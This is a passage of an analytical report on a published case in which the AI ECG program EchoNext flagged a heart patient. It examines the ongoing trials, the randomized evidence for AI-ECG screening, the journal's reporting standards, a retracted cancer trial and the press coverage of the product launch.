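The flag didn't remove that danger at once, either. Doctors recommend an implanted defibrillator for certain patients whose ejection fraction is 35 percent or less despite the best drug treatment, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *ESC 2026* (2026), and it takes time to find out whether the drugs work. His gene variant could have justified implanting one sooner, but the public accounts don't mention a defibrillator.

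The remaining possibility is that he would have come back too ill for a transplant. When a heart fails for long enough, the kidneys and liver can fail too, and high pressure can permanently damage the blood vessels of the lungs. Any of these can rule out a transplant. But a late diagnosis doesn't always mean a late transplant, because US rules give high priority to patients who need a temporary heart pump. This patient needed one even with the early diagnosis.

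A rough calculation shows how bad his prospects had to be for Kolata's claim to hold. If his risk of sudden death before returning was 5 percent, his total risk would reach 50 percent only if he also had about a 47 percent chance of dying once he was back:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.47) ≈ 0.50

Patients who arrive in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can no longer pump enough blood to the other organs, can face odds about that bad. But he might well have come back before he reached that stage.

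The flag gave him time under cardiologists' care. Early diagnosis usually helps because drug treatment starts sooner. In his case the drugs failed, but his doctors could watch him get worse, identify the gene variant and put in a pump when he needed it. That surely improved his chances and may have saved his life, though the evidence doesn't support saying it "most likely" did.

### The SAGE trial

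SAGE (Structural Heart Disease Diagnosis using Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department) could provide many of the missing numbers, but little about its design is public. NewYork-Presbyterian calls the trial prospective, meaning that researchers enroll patients and then follow them. Prospective trials aren't necessarily randomized, and the hospital mentions no comparison group or primary outcome (the main result a trial is designed to measure) in its accounts.

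Two other documents describe what looks like the same project or an earlier plan for it, though neither uses the name SAGE. In *Implementation of a Deep Learning Model Using Electrocardiogram Tracings to Address Disparities*, Daniels outlined a plan to run EchoNext in six emergency departments of one urban health system. A flag from EchoNext would trigger an alert in the patient's electronic record, and the hospital would refer the patient to an existing tele-paramedicine program. The program's staff would arrange an echocardiogram and any cardiology care after the patient had gone home. Daniels wanted to find more disease without giving emergency doctors more work.

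The other document, *Using AI to find hidden structural heart problems from ECGs*, summarizes a National Institutes of Health grant to Columbia for the same kind of screening, also in six departments. Elias now says there are eight departments, so the project may have grown.

If SAGE follows Daniels's plan, the callback a week after the visit was intended. Under that plan, the alert is for follow-up after discharge, not for stopping a doctor from sending a patient home that day. This is a sensible way to avoid burdening a busy department when a patient has a mildly leaking valve, but for a man at risk of sudden death it loses most of the advantage of a program that reads an ECG in minutes.

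No results from SAGE had appeared by early December 2026. Their value will depend heavily on whether SAGE has a comparison group. Without one, the researchers can count flags, scans and diagnoses, but they can't tell how many of those diagnoses doctors would have made anyway. Judging by the silent run, that number would be large.

### The HEART-AI trial

A trial in Montreal does have a comparison group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification*, a registry entry, describes a plan to enroll 16,160 patients at the Montreal Heart Institute. The researchers randomly assign patients to two groups. In one, the doctor who opens the ECG sees EchoNext's score and a recommendation on how urgently to order an echocardiogram. In the other, the software hides both.

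The trial enrolls new patients from outpatient clinics and from the part of the emergency department that treats people well enough to walk in. It excludes anyone whom a cardiologist or internist has formally evaluated for a heart condition. The man in Queens might have qualified if he had lived in Montreal, so this trial is closer to his situation than most.

Its primary outcome is the time from the first ECG to a diagnosis of structural heart disease by echocardiogram or MRI. The researchers will also compare how many patients in each group are found to have the disease, and how long those at high or intermediate risk wait for a scan. The trial is enrolling by invitation and has posted no results.

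Nobody yet knows whether acting on EchoNext's flags does more good than harm overall, and the most direct way to find out is to hide some patients' scores from their doctors. This may be hard to accept when a hidden score could be a warning like this man's, but the patients in the comparison group get the same care they would get in any hospital that doesn't use EchoNext.

HEART-AI has weaknesses too. Patients in both groups may see the same doctors, who could become more alert to heart disease in everyone after a few months of using EchoNext. That would make the program look less useful than it is. The registry entry also counts a systolic pressure of 25 mmHg in the lung arteries as disease, although that pressure is normal and EchoNext's developers used a cutoff of 45. The entry probably contains a mistake, because doctors long used 25 as the cutoff for the *average* pressure. If the researchers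 apply the cutoff as written, they will label many healthy people as ill.

HEART-AI measures how fast doctors make a diagnosis, and a faster diagnosis doesn't always help the patient. Suppose a disease will kill someone in 2030 whatever doctors do. If doctors find it in 2026 instead of 2028, the patient lives four years after the diagnosis instead of two, but still dies in 2030. Researchers call this apparent gain in survival lead-time bias.

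### What randomized trials have found

In the 2021 trial, Yao and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see an AI program's results or to work as usual. The program looked only for a low ejection fraction, which they defined as 50 percent or less. When it flagged a patient, the clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and further emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. Even so, only 49.6 percent of flagged patients had an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1 percent in the usual-care group.

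Tsai and colleagues used an on-screen alert for doctors who weren't cardiologists. The alert didn't lead to more scans. Doctors who saw it scanned 231 of 629 flagged patients and found a low ejection fraction in 79. Doctors in the group without alerts scanned 248 of the 583 patients the program would have flagged and found a low ejection fraction in 50. The alerts may have helped doctors choose the right patients to scan, or prompted them to consult a cardiologist, which they did more often.

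That explanation is plausible but shaky, because the researchers came up with it after seeing the data. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rate the trial at high risk of bias. They point out that the researchers changed the main outcome's definition and the follow-up period, and updated the trial registry after they had finished collecting data.

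Some of the same Taiwanese researchers had earlier published a trial with death as its main outcome, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). Its program estimated a hospital patient's risk of dying instead of looking for a particular heart disease, and warned the doctor when the risk was high. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomized trials of medical AI published until then had reducing deaths as its main outcome.

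| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care, 2021 | 22,641 | Low ejection fraction diagnosed within 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Taiwan, inpatients, 2025 | 13,631 | Low ejection fraction diagnosed within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Taiwan, inpatients, 2025 | 13,631 | Death within 30 days | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Taiwan, inpatients, 2024 | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |

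The 2024 result amounts to about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Taj and colleagues rate that trial at low risk of bias, and it is the best evidence that an AI reading of an ECG can save lives, but it needs repeating. The confidence interval for the reduction in the rate of death runs from 1 to 30 percent. Among high-risk patients, 0.2 percent died of heart causes with the alert and 2.4 percent without it, an implausibly large effect for a warning message that must be based on few deaths. The researchers also don't know exactly how the alerts helped, though high-risk patients received more intensive care.

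The result has little bearing on EchoNext in any case. The patients behind that result were already in the hospital and were far more likely to die soon than most people who go home from an emergency department. Their doctors could also act on a warning immediately, but the team in New York had to find the patient first.

In ARISE, a Taiwanese trial at a single hospital, a program that spotted heart attacks on ECGs cut the time from arrival to the opening of the blocked artery from 96 minutes to 82. The odds of dying of heart causes were 27 percent lower, according to the review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*. Speed matters in a heart attack because treatment works best within hours. Heart failure from a gene variant usually develops over years, so saving a few minutes matters much less.

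In October 2026, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues combined the US trial and the 2025 Taiwanese trial with a smaller one in pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. They calculated that doctors would find one extra person with a low ejection fraction for every 204 people screened, without ordering significantly more echocardiograms. But the Nigerian trial required an echocardiogram for everyone in its AI group, so some of its extra diagnoses may have come from those echocardiograms rather than from the AI.

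Ahmed and colleagues call the certainty of the main result high in their text but rate it low in their table. The low rating is more convincing because the doctors knew who had an AI result and the trials measured somewhat different things. The combined analysis also has no data on whether patients lived longer or stayed out of the hospital.

Ahmed and colleagues list two more trials as ongoing, but one, a US trial of a program from the company Anumana, has stopped. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* lists it as terminated with 11,610 patients and gives no reason. The other, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ECG Low Ejection Fraction Detection and Guiding in AI Navigated Treatment Era*, is enrolling by invitation in Taiwan and lists cost-benefit analysis among its topics.

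Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British primary care practices to receive AI stethoscopes or to carry on as before. The device records heart sounds and a 15-second ECG from a single lead. After a year, the practices with the stethoscopes had not found more heart failure. Their rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times that of the other practices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

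The doctors hadn't used the device much, recording 12,725 examinations in practices with more than 700,000 registered patients. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that it added extra steps to appointments and didn't fit well with the practices' record systems. Patients examined with it had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as those who weren't. But doctors presumably used it when they already suspected a heart problem, so this difference is weaker evidence for the device than it seems.

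EchoNext avoids part of this trouble because it can read every ECG automatically. But someone still has to act when it flags a patient, and in the US trial half of the flagged patients never had a scan.

EchoNext is one of many AI products sold without evidence that patients do better. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorization, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The other 1,354 may still be useful, and some do technical jobs for which a trial of deaths would make little sense. But such a trial does make sense for a program that selects people for heart scans, because its purpose is to get patients treated before they become seriously ill.

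### What 1,000 ECGs might yield

A simple calculation can show what EchoNext might achieve and which missing facts matter most. It starts with 1,000 people who have an ECG and have never had an echocardiogram, and counts only disease that doctors wouldn't have looked for within a year without an alert.

| Step | People per 1,000 ECGs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EchoNext flags them | 90 | Known, from the silent run |
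| Doctors scan them within a year anyway | 50 | Known, from the silent run |
| They have a scan only because of the alert | 20 | Assumed: half of the other 40 |
| That scan finds disease | 8 | Assumed: 40% of the extra scans |
| The finding leads to useful treatment | 4 | Assumed: half of those with disease |
| They avoid death in the next few years | 0.2 | Assumed: treatment lowers the risk by 5 percentage points |

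On these assumptions, the program prevents one death for every 5,000 ECGs. The eight extra diagnoses per 1,000 are consistent with the trials. Doctors in those trials found about five extra people per 1,000 with a low ejection fraction, and EchoNext also looks for valve disease and other problems, so a higher number is plausible.

At the illustrative price of $500 each, the 20 extra scans cost $10,000. Twelve of the 20 people don't have the disease. They lose a day and probably worry for a week or two, and some will have further tests for harmless findings. That share isn't shocking, since *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* (2026) reports that more than 40 percent of first outpatient echocardiograms show nothing clinically significant. Staff also have to review all 90 flags and call many of the patients. The version of EchoNext now on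 sale would add greatly to that work, because it would flag far more people at the cutoff the company tested.

Each death avoided would then cost about $50,000 in extra scans, before the cost of staff, software and treatment. That would be good value, but the figure depends almost entirely on guesses, and two defensible sets of guesses give results that differ by a factor of 40. If only 15 percent of the extra scans find disease, a third of those patients receive useful treatment, and treatment lowers their risk of death by 2 percentage points, the program prevents one death per 50,000 ECGs, at a cost of $500,000 in extra scans. If those figures are instead 60 percent, two-thirds and 10 points, it prevents one death per 1,250 ECGs, at a cost of $12,500.

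The calculation leaves out patients who would have had a scan within the year anyway but get one sooner because of the alert. The man in Queens was probably one of them. To include them, researchers would have to measure how much time the alert saves and how much harm the delay would have done. HEART-AI should help measure the time saved.

SAGE is probably too small to show whether EchoNext prevents deaths. If half of its 54,000 patients are in a comparison group and 2 percent of patients die during the study, each group would have about 540 deaths, and chance alone could easily make the totals differ by 30. At 0.2 deaths avoided per 1,000 ECGs, EchoNext would prevent about five deaths. A trial that randomized only flagged patients at many hospitals, and counted admissions for heart failure as well as deaths, would be much more likely to detect a benefit.

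## What the journal should have required

*Nature Medicine* should have required the report to include the name of the cardiac injury marker, its value, and the score EchoNext gave the patient's ECG. Two earlier single-patient reports on ECG programs from the Mayo Clinic include all of this in a few lines, so the short format is a poor excuse for leaving it out. Prasad is right about the missing blood result, but he has much less evidence for his broader charge that the journal's editors lack clinical expertise.

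### A case report in the letters section

Prasad calls the article a case report, and NewYork-Presbyterian calls it a "peer-reviewed case", but the journal published it as a Correspondence, which most journals use for letters and opinions. The label matters because editors expect less evidence from a letter than from a study.

Manusights' *Nature Medicine Formatting Requirements*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, summarizes the journal's rules as of October 8, 2026. Its list of formats does not include case reports. A Correspondence has no abstract and must contain "no new research data". The guide refers authors to the journal for the word limit and does not cover whether outside experts review a Correspondence.

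A strict editor could have rejected the article under the rule on new data, because the patient was in the SAGE trial and his risk rating and echocardiogram came from it. The editors presumably took "research data" to mean the results of a study and saw one man's story as an illustration for a letter about AI screening. That reading is reasonable, but it is awkward for authors, because the more fully they describe the patient, the more their letter looks like the research that the format excludes.

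The journal also publishes Brief Communications of up to 2,000 words with up to two figures or tables. That would have been enough for the ECG, the echocardiogram and a table of test results. If the editors thought one patient was too little for a research format, they could have suggested a journal that publishes case reports.

According to Medical Economics, Pathway Labs called the article the first peer-reviewed account of its kind. That claim is hard to assess, but it may well be true, since many journals let an editor decide whether to send a letter to outside reviewers. If it is true, the reviewers let the article through without the name of the blood test, which makes the omission worse. A cardiologist or an emergency physician would normally want to know which test it was before reading further.

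### What the CARE guidelines cover

CARE, short for "case report", is a 13-item checklist for authors who describe a patient. More than 400 journals endorse it, according to EQUATOR Network's *The CARE reporting guideline for writing clinical case report articles* (2013). It sets out how fully authors should report a case, and the network warns against using it to appraise a case report's quality. It also doesn't assess whether the doctors treated the patient well.

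*Nature Medicine* may not have been obliged to apply CARE, the reporting guideline for case reports. Manusights writes that the journal follows EQUATOR's recommendations for clinical studies, but it names only guidelines for trials, observational studies, prediction models, biomarker studies and reviews. CARE is still the most widely accepted list of what readers need to know about a patient. The table covers the items relevant to the dispute.

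| CARE item | What is public about this report | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, family and social history | Smoke exposure, tobacco and the gene variant, but no family history | Partly |
| Examination findings | Heart rate, oxygen level and breath sounds | Unknown beyond these |
| Diagnostic tests | ECG and echocardiogram shown, X-ray described, cardiac marker unnamed | No |
| Diagnostic reasoning, including other diagnoses considered | Asthma and some of the grounds for it | Unknown |
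| Timeline, as a figure or table | Four days of symptoms, a week to the scan, six months to the transplant | Unknown |
| Strengths and limits of the care | The authors call the presentation "atypical" | Unknown |
| Patient's perspective | He spoke to the New York Times | Unknown |
| Informed consent | He spoke to the press under his own name | Unknown |

The report's one clear failure under CARE's checklist is that it leaves a test unnamed, so nobody can tell what the doctors measured. This is also the most important failure for the dispute. The checklist doesn't explicitly require a value for every test, so the words "mildly increased" could arguably satisfy it. Prasad's demand for "all raw imaging" goes further than CARE. A radiologist's description of a clear chest X-ray would normally satisfy the checklist, though the image would have been useful here because the doctors relied on it.

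The authors had most reason to avoid the item on strengths and limits. To cover it properly, they would have had to discuss why doctors at their own hospital system sent the man home with two abnormal heart tests. Patients in New York generally have two and a half years to sue for malpractice, so he could still have sued when the article appeared. That may explain some of the report's vagueness, although nobody has said so, but it would not justify it.

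The patient's perspective could have changed the medical facts in the report. If the authors had asked him to write a paragraph, they would probably have learned that he remembered coughing up blood, and they could have checked this against his chart. The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), a reprint of Kolata's article, also gives his occupation as caregiver and security guard. CARE lists a patient's occupation among the basic facts to report, which could matter for someone with a lung complaint.

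He evidently agreed to a newspaper interview, but that is different from agreeing to have his medical details published in a journal. Manusights writes that *Nature Medicine* requires a statement of informed consent for all human research participants, so the article quite likely has one.

### No checklist for one patient and an AI program

Researchers have written several reporting guidelines for medical AI, but none of the main ones covers reports on a single patient. STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, CONSORT-AI for randomized trials, and SPIRIT-AI for trial plans. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* compares some of these guidelines and introduces another. Radiologists have their own version of CARE, the guideline for case reports, described in *CARE-radiology statement explanation and elaboration* (2024). There appears to be no equivalent for AI, and even the Journal of Medical Artificial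 Intelligence uses ordinary CARE for its case reports, as its editors explain in *Application of the CARE guideline as reporting standard*.

The closest match is DECIDE-AI, a checklist for early studies in which doctors use an AI program on real patients. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Authors who follow it describe current practice for the disease, who will use the program and where it fits into a patient's care. These details are central to the case in Queens because the patient waited a week for his echocardiogram.

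CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, set out, adds 14 items to the usual list for trials. Several would suit a case report with almost no change:

- which version of the program the doctors used
- what result the program gave
- how that result contributed to the doctors' decision
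- what errors the program made

Researchers don't always follow this list even in trials. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* found that every trial it reviewed reported the program's output and how it fed into decisions, but only 20 percent named the program's version. If the Nature Medicine report left out the version, the omission would be a common one.

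The version matters because the developers may have changed the program or its cutoff between February 2025, when EchoNext flagged this patient, and June 2026, when the FDA cleared the product now on sale. If they did, his case doesn't show that the current product would flag him. His score would help settle this, but the public accounts describe him only as "high risk". If his score was near the top of the scale, almost any version would probably have caught him, but if it was just above the cutoff, a hospital with a stricter setting could have missed him.

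### Two reports that gave the numbers

*Diagnosis and treatment of new heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* (Harmon, Witt and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient rather like the one in Queens. He was 41, had no known heart disease and had become breathless over four days. Unlike the man in Queens, he was severely obese and badly swollen, and a scan of his abdomen suggested liver disease, which can also cause swelling. The report takes up three journal pages.

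*Artificial Intelligence Assists in the Early Identification of Cardiac Amyloidosis* (Kenyon, Pereyra Pietri and colleagues, 2024) describes a 69-year-old woman with three weeks of breathlessness and an abnormal heart rhythm. An AI program read her ECG and flagged amyloidosis, a rare disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart and other organs. Biopsies later confirmed the diagnosis.

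| | Harmon and colleagues | Kenyon and colleagues | *Nature Medicine* case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin | 85 ng/L (normal up to 15), steady | 24 ng/L (normal below 10), steady | Unnamed marker, "mildly increased" |
| NT-proBNP | 2,845 pg/mL (normal up to 51) | 2,609 pg/mL (normal below 540) | Not in the public accounts |
| Signs of excess fluid | Swollen legs, abdomen and lower chest | Swollen ankles, bulging neck veins, crackles in the lungs | Not in the public accounts |
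| AI result | 97.88% and 98.67% for a weak heart, from two ECGs | 93.1% for amyloidosis | "High risk" |
| Cutoff for a flag | Shown by color, without a figure | 48.5% | Not in the public accounts |

Kenyon and colleagues also call their patient's troponin "mildly elevated", but in about a dozen words they add the value, the normal limit and that it stayed level on repeat testing. Their one sentence on the examination covers all three signs that Prasad suspects the doctors in Queens left out. Two such sentences in the *Nature Medicine* report would have either removed the basis for much of his post or made it much stronger.

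Harmon and colleagues' report also shows why the details matter, because they undercut its main claim. Harmon and colleagues write that the program "greatly assisted" in a faster diagnosis. But by their own account, the doctors had already found a very high NT-proBNP, admitted the man and started treating him for excess fluid before they looked at the AI result. Under almost any guideline, that blood test would have led to an echocardiogram, so the program probably added little. Readers can work this out because the report includes the necessary details.

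The figures that Kenyon and colleagues published contain a similar surprise. The program gave the woman an 89 percent probability of a low ejection fraction, but her echocardiogram showed a normal one of 55 percent. That looks like a false alarm from the same ECG that led to the correct flag for amyloidosis. They don't discuss it, but they deserve credit for publishing it, since a reader of the *Nature Medicine* case would want to know whether EchoNext also flagged problems that the man didn't have.

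A score can mislead if it appears alone. The developers trained the amyloidosis program on a group in which 60 percent of patients had the disease, so its score of 93.1 percent is not the chance that an ordinary patient has it. Kenyon and colleagues report a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. If 1 percent of the people tested had amyloidosis, a generous assumption, the program would flag about 8 sick people and 149 healthy ones in every 1,000, so about one flag in 19 would be correct. Editors who ask for a score should also ask for the cutoff and how often flags are correct.

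Both reports are imperfect models because they describe successes and come from the institution that developed the programs. But Harmon and colleagues state that they followed CARE and had the patient's consent, even though they published in a small specialist journal with far fewer resources than *Nature Medicine*.

### How far the short format excuses the gaps

The authors can reasonably argue that they wanted to alert doctors to something new, a heart transplant that began with an AI flag, and that a letter is a quick way to do that. The article is adequate as a report of these events, since readers don't need a troponin value to believe that EchoNext flagged the man, that an echocardiogram showed a failing heart and that surgeons later replaced it.

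The evidence on EchoNext's accuracy was also available elsewhere, in the validation study its developers had published in *Nature* eleven months earlier. Repeating it in a letter would have made no sense.

Guidance on case reports also allows for brevity. *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports* recounts how CARE's creators tried to balance detail with concise writing. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series* advises authors to aim for a "sufficiently complete clinical picture", not every possible detail, and to imagine telling the story to a health professional who never met the patient.

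But the report also claimed that doctors could have overlooked the disease because of its "atypical presentation". That depends on what the emergency doctors could see, and the validation study has no information on this man's visit. To judge the claim, a reader needs the full test results and examination findings. Most of this could have fit in a small table. If there was no space for one, the report should have dropped the word "atypical".

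The defense doesn't justify leaving out EchoNext's score either. A letter about an AI flag should include what the AI reported, and a single number takes almost no space. The letter should also have included a sentence explaining the week between the flag and the scan.

A troponin value wouldn't help anyone identify the patient, though privacy is sometimes a good reason to withhold other clinical details, especially when the patient has a rare gene variant.

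### The retracted cancer trial

Prasad's other example of poor editing is a trial on the timing of cancer treatment that the journal published on February 2, 2026. He describes it as a study of chemotherapy, but the patients received chemotherapy combined with immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumor. The 210 patients had advanced lung cancer. Those who had their first four treatments before 3 p.m. went a median of 11.3 months before the disease got worse or they died, compared with 5.7 months for those treated later in the day.

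The journal posted a warning about the paper on February 19 and retracted it on June 24, two days after it published the heart case. The editors "no longer have confidence in the integrity of the results" because of the number and nature of the problems, according to the retraction note quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *Nature Medicine Retracts Viral Lung Cancer Timing Study After Four-Month Investigation* (2026). The corresponding authors agreed to the retraction and attributed the problems with their documents largely to administrative errors.

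Prasad writes that any good review would have found the deficiencies at the outset. For several of them, he is right:

- The trial's public registry entry showed that the researchers had changed the main outcomes and almost entirely rewritten the rules on who could join.
- The protocol carried a date of January 2022 but cited articles from 2023 and 2024.
- Not one patient dropped out of follow-up in the first year.
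- Not one patient in either group stopped treatment because of side effects.

The curve showing how long patients went without their cancer getting worse was also too smooth. The protocol called for a scan every two treatment cycles, or about every six weeks. Doctors mostly discover tumor growth on scans, so the curve should have dropped in steps. The researchers later said that the pandemic had disrupted the schedule.

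A reviewer could have checked the side effects with a calculator. Fierce Pharma's *Nature retracts provocative PD-1 study that tied lung cancer survival to treatment* mentions another Chinese lung cancer trial, of a similar drug combination, in which 4.5 percent of patients stopped treatment because of side effects. At that rate, about nine of the 210 patients would have stopped, and the chance that none did would be:

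(1 − 0.045)^210 ≈ 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,000

The true rate could have been lower, since the drugs and the patients differed. If it were 2 percent, the chance would still be only about 1 in 70.

Other problems would have been hard for a reviewer to find. The journal's investigators needed the researchers' source data to discover that nearly every patient was assigned to a group on the day of treatment, which is unusual. They also compared the original Chinese protocol with the translations the journal had received.

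The trial gives weaker support to Prasad's remedy of putting practicing clinicians on the staff. Charu Aggarwal, who leads the head, neck and chest cancer practice at Penn Medicine, told Fierce Pharma that it was "not surprising" that nobody stopped treatment, given careful management of side effects. Topol, also a physician, at first called the study probably the best proof yet that the timing of treatment matters. The journal needed someone to compare the paper with its registry entry and protocol, which requires patience more than clinical experience. Prasad's remedy fits the heart case much better, because almost any doctor who treats chest pain would have asked for the troponin.

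### The editors and their own standard

Prasad's doubts about the editors' clinical expertise are only partly justified. The chief editor, João Monteiro, has a medical degree from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, according to Aging Pharma. He then completed a doctorate on autoimmune disease, did research at the US National Institutes of Health, became a professional editor in 2013 and has run *Nature Medicine* since 2017. Prasad is wrong if he means medical training, but he has a better point if he means current practice, since Monteiro's published career after medical school is in research and editing.

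Besides Monteiro, the staff includes two deputy editors, Saheli Sadanand and Liam Messin, and several senior editors, according to a list on Kris Yotam's wiki that doesn't describe their training. It isn't publicly known which editor handled the heart case. Journals with full-time editors usually get their clinical expertise from outside reviewers, so whether a cardiologist or an emergency physician read the manuscript matters more than which editors have medical degrees.

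Monteiro also knows the standards for reporting medical AI. He belongs to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, and a J. Monteiro, presumably the same person, is one of many authors on Liu and colleagues' CONSORT-AI guideline. An editor who helped write that guideline would know that a report should include an AI program's output. The gaps in the heart case are therefore unlikely to be due to ignorance. The editors more likely applied a lower standard because the article was a letter.

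In late April 2026, two months before publishing the EchoNext report, *Nature Medicine*'s editors asked others for a higher standard of evidence than they required for the report. They argued in an editorial that evidence of AI tools' value to patients, providers or health systems "remains scarce", Futurism reported. The editorial covered predictive models and tools that support doctors' decisions as well as chatbots, according to Developments Today's *Medical AI is spreading faster than the evidence behind it*, so it applies to EchoNext. MLO's *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI* adds that the editors saw "no clear agreement" on how much evidence should be necessary before claims of such value are credible. They wanted evaluation guidelines that consider the effect on patients, not just statistical measures.

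Publishing the heart case was consistent with the journal's editorial. The case describes a patient's outcome, which the editors had said was missing from much of the research, and a journal can print an interesting event without treating it as proof. But the authors also presented this patient and two others as a demonstration that AI diagnosis works in practice, which is the kind of claim the editorial warned about. The editors should have asked the authors to cut that claim, or to add how many people EchoNext had flagged in the trial and how many of them turned out to be ill.

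## How the New York Times reported the case

Kolata's article is fairer than its opening suggests. Readers who finish it learn that the patient's ECG was abnormal and that a cardiologist with time to think would have ordered an echocardiogram. But they don't learn that a blood test had also suggested a heart problem, or how often EchoNext is wrong. Without those facts, it is hard to tell whether the program did something remarkable or the patient simply shouldn't have been discharged.

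### What a reader could learn

The headline, "Doctors thought it was asthma. A.I. flagged a serious heart problem", is accurate. But Kolata writes in the first sentence that AI "most likely saved" the man's life, without attributing the claim to anyone. The evidence supports only that it may have done so.

She then writes that researchers were using EchoNext to look for patterns "a human would not detect". Strictly, this describes what the researchers hoped to find in ECGs generally, not in this patient's ECG. But it comes in a paragraph that begins "Luckily", just before the program flags him, so many readers will assume no doctor could have seen anything wrong with his ECG. Two paragraphs earlier, Kolata had written that the ECG was abnormal. Six paragraphs later, Mehran says what a cardiologist would have done about it, and near the end Elias concedes that some patterns humans miss can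 seem obvious.

Kolata never reconciles these statements, but the difference matters to patients. If the doctors overlooked a visible warning, anyone who leaves an emergency department with an abnormal ECG should ask what the abnormality means and who will follow up on it.

Kolata reports that the flag came from a clinical trial but doesn't give the trial's size or mention that it had no published results. She writes that researchers were analyzing all ECGs in the hospital system, but Elias describes the trial as covering eight emergency departments. She may have combined the trial with his team's wider work.

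She repeats the claim of OpenEvidence's Travis Zack that the FDA had "approved" EchoNext, when the agency had only cleared it.

She writes that the hope is for AI to add to doctors' skills and flag what they overlook, not to replace them. This counts against Prasad's complaint about claims that AI has overtaken doctors.

### What the article left out

Kolata's most important omission is the patient's raised marker of cardiac injury, which the journal article mentioned vaguely. Only the ECG is stronger published evidence against the discharge. Kolata also leaves out the patient's smoking.

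But she also doesn't mention that the patient's oxygen level was normal or that he felt better after asthma treatment, facts that favor the emergency doctors. In her version, the doctors hear about the wildfire smoke and send him home with an inhaler, which makes them look more careless than they do in the hospital's account. Because the omissions don't all protect the hospital or flatter the program, they look more like the result of condensing a complicated visit into three short paragraphs.

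Nobody in the article criticizes the discharge. Mehran comes closest, but she largely excuses it. Kolata does not quote an emergency physician, who could have said whether the discharge was reasonable, or a screening specialist, who could have explained why one success is little evidence of a program's overall value.

The article has no figures on EchoNext's accuracy, though the developers had published them eleven months earlier. One sentence on how often the program misses disease and how often it flags healthy people would have been enough. Kolata could have made room for it by trimming her discussion of OpenEvidence, which took up four of her 23 paragraphs.

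### A checklist for health news

HealthNewsReview.org, a project founded by the journalist Gary Schwitzer, graded news stories about medical tests and treatments on ten criteria. The table applies them to Kolata's article.

| Criterion | What the article contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | EchoNext is free to doctors on OpenEvidence; no price for the scans that follow | No |
| Benefits in numbers | One patient's recovery | No |
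| Harms | Nothing on false alarms, missed disease or needless scans | No |
| Quality of the evidence | A trial is under way; no warning about relying on one case | No |
| No exaggeration of the disease | A rare disorder, described as rare | Yes |
| Independent sources and conflicts of interest | Mehran's comments and Elias's company; nothing on investors | Mostly |
| Comparison with alternatives | Echocardiogram explained; no blood test for heart strain or bedside ultrasound | Partly |
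| Availability | Through OpenEvidence | Yes |
| Novelty | First tool of its kind on OpenEvidence; no mention of rival ECG programs | Partly |
| More than a press release | Interviews with three doctors | Yes |

In *A Guide to Reading Health Care News Stories* (2014), Schwitzer reported that the project's reviewers had graded 1,889 health stories by US news organizations and found most unsatisfactory on costs, benefits, harms, the quality of the evidence and comparison with alternatives. Kolata's article falls at least partly short on the same five, so it is a fairly typical medical news story, with better sourcing than many.

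The article discusses money, so its gap on costs is easy to miss. Elias warns that scanning everyone with an abnormal ECG would be ruinously expensive, and readers learn that the program is free, so they could easily conclude that EchoNext saves money. *Two new artificial intelligence products that can improve cardiac care* (employercoverage, 2026) told employers to expect higher costs, because such tools find more patients who qualify for expensive treatment. The newsletter gives no figures to support this prediction, but it is at least as plausible as a saving.

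### The launch and who had a stake in it

Kolata's article appeared one day before EchoNext's commercial launch. The table shows the main events and which of them she reported.

| Date | Event | In Kolata's article? |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2025 | The American College of Cardiology announces a partnership with OpenEvidence | No |
| February 2, 2026 | The FDA receives the application for EchoNext | No |
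| June 8 | The FDA clears EchoNext | Yes, as a recent approval |
| June 22 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the case | Yes |
| June 23 | Pathway Labs announces free access through OpenEvidence | Yes, a day early |
| June 23 | Pathway Labs announces $8.5 million in funding | No |
| June 23 | NewYork-Presbyterian discloses that it invested | No |

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency's public record of the decision, gives the dates of the application and the clearance. Pathway Labs waited 15 days to announce the clearance, until the day after the journal article and the newspaper story appeared. The article and the story were both good publicity for a company about to introduce its product.

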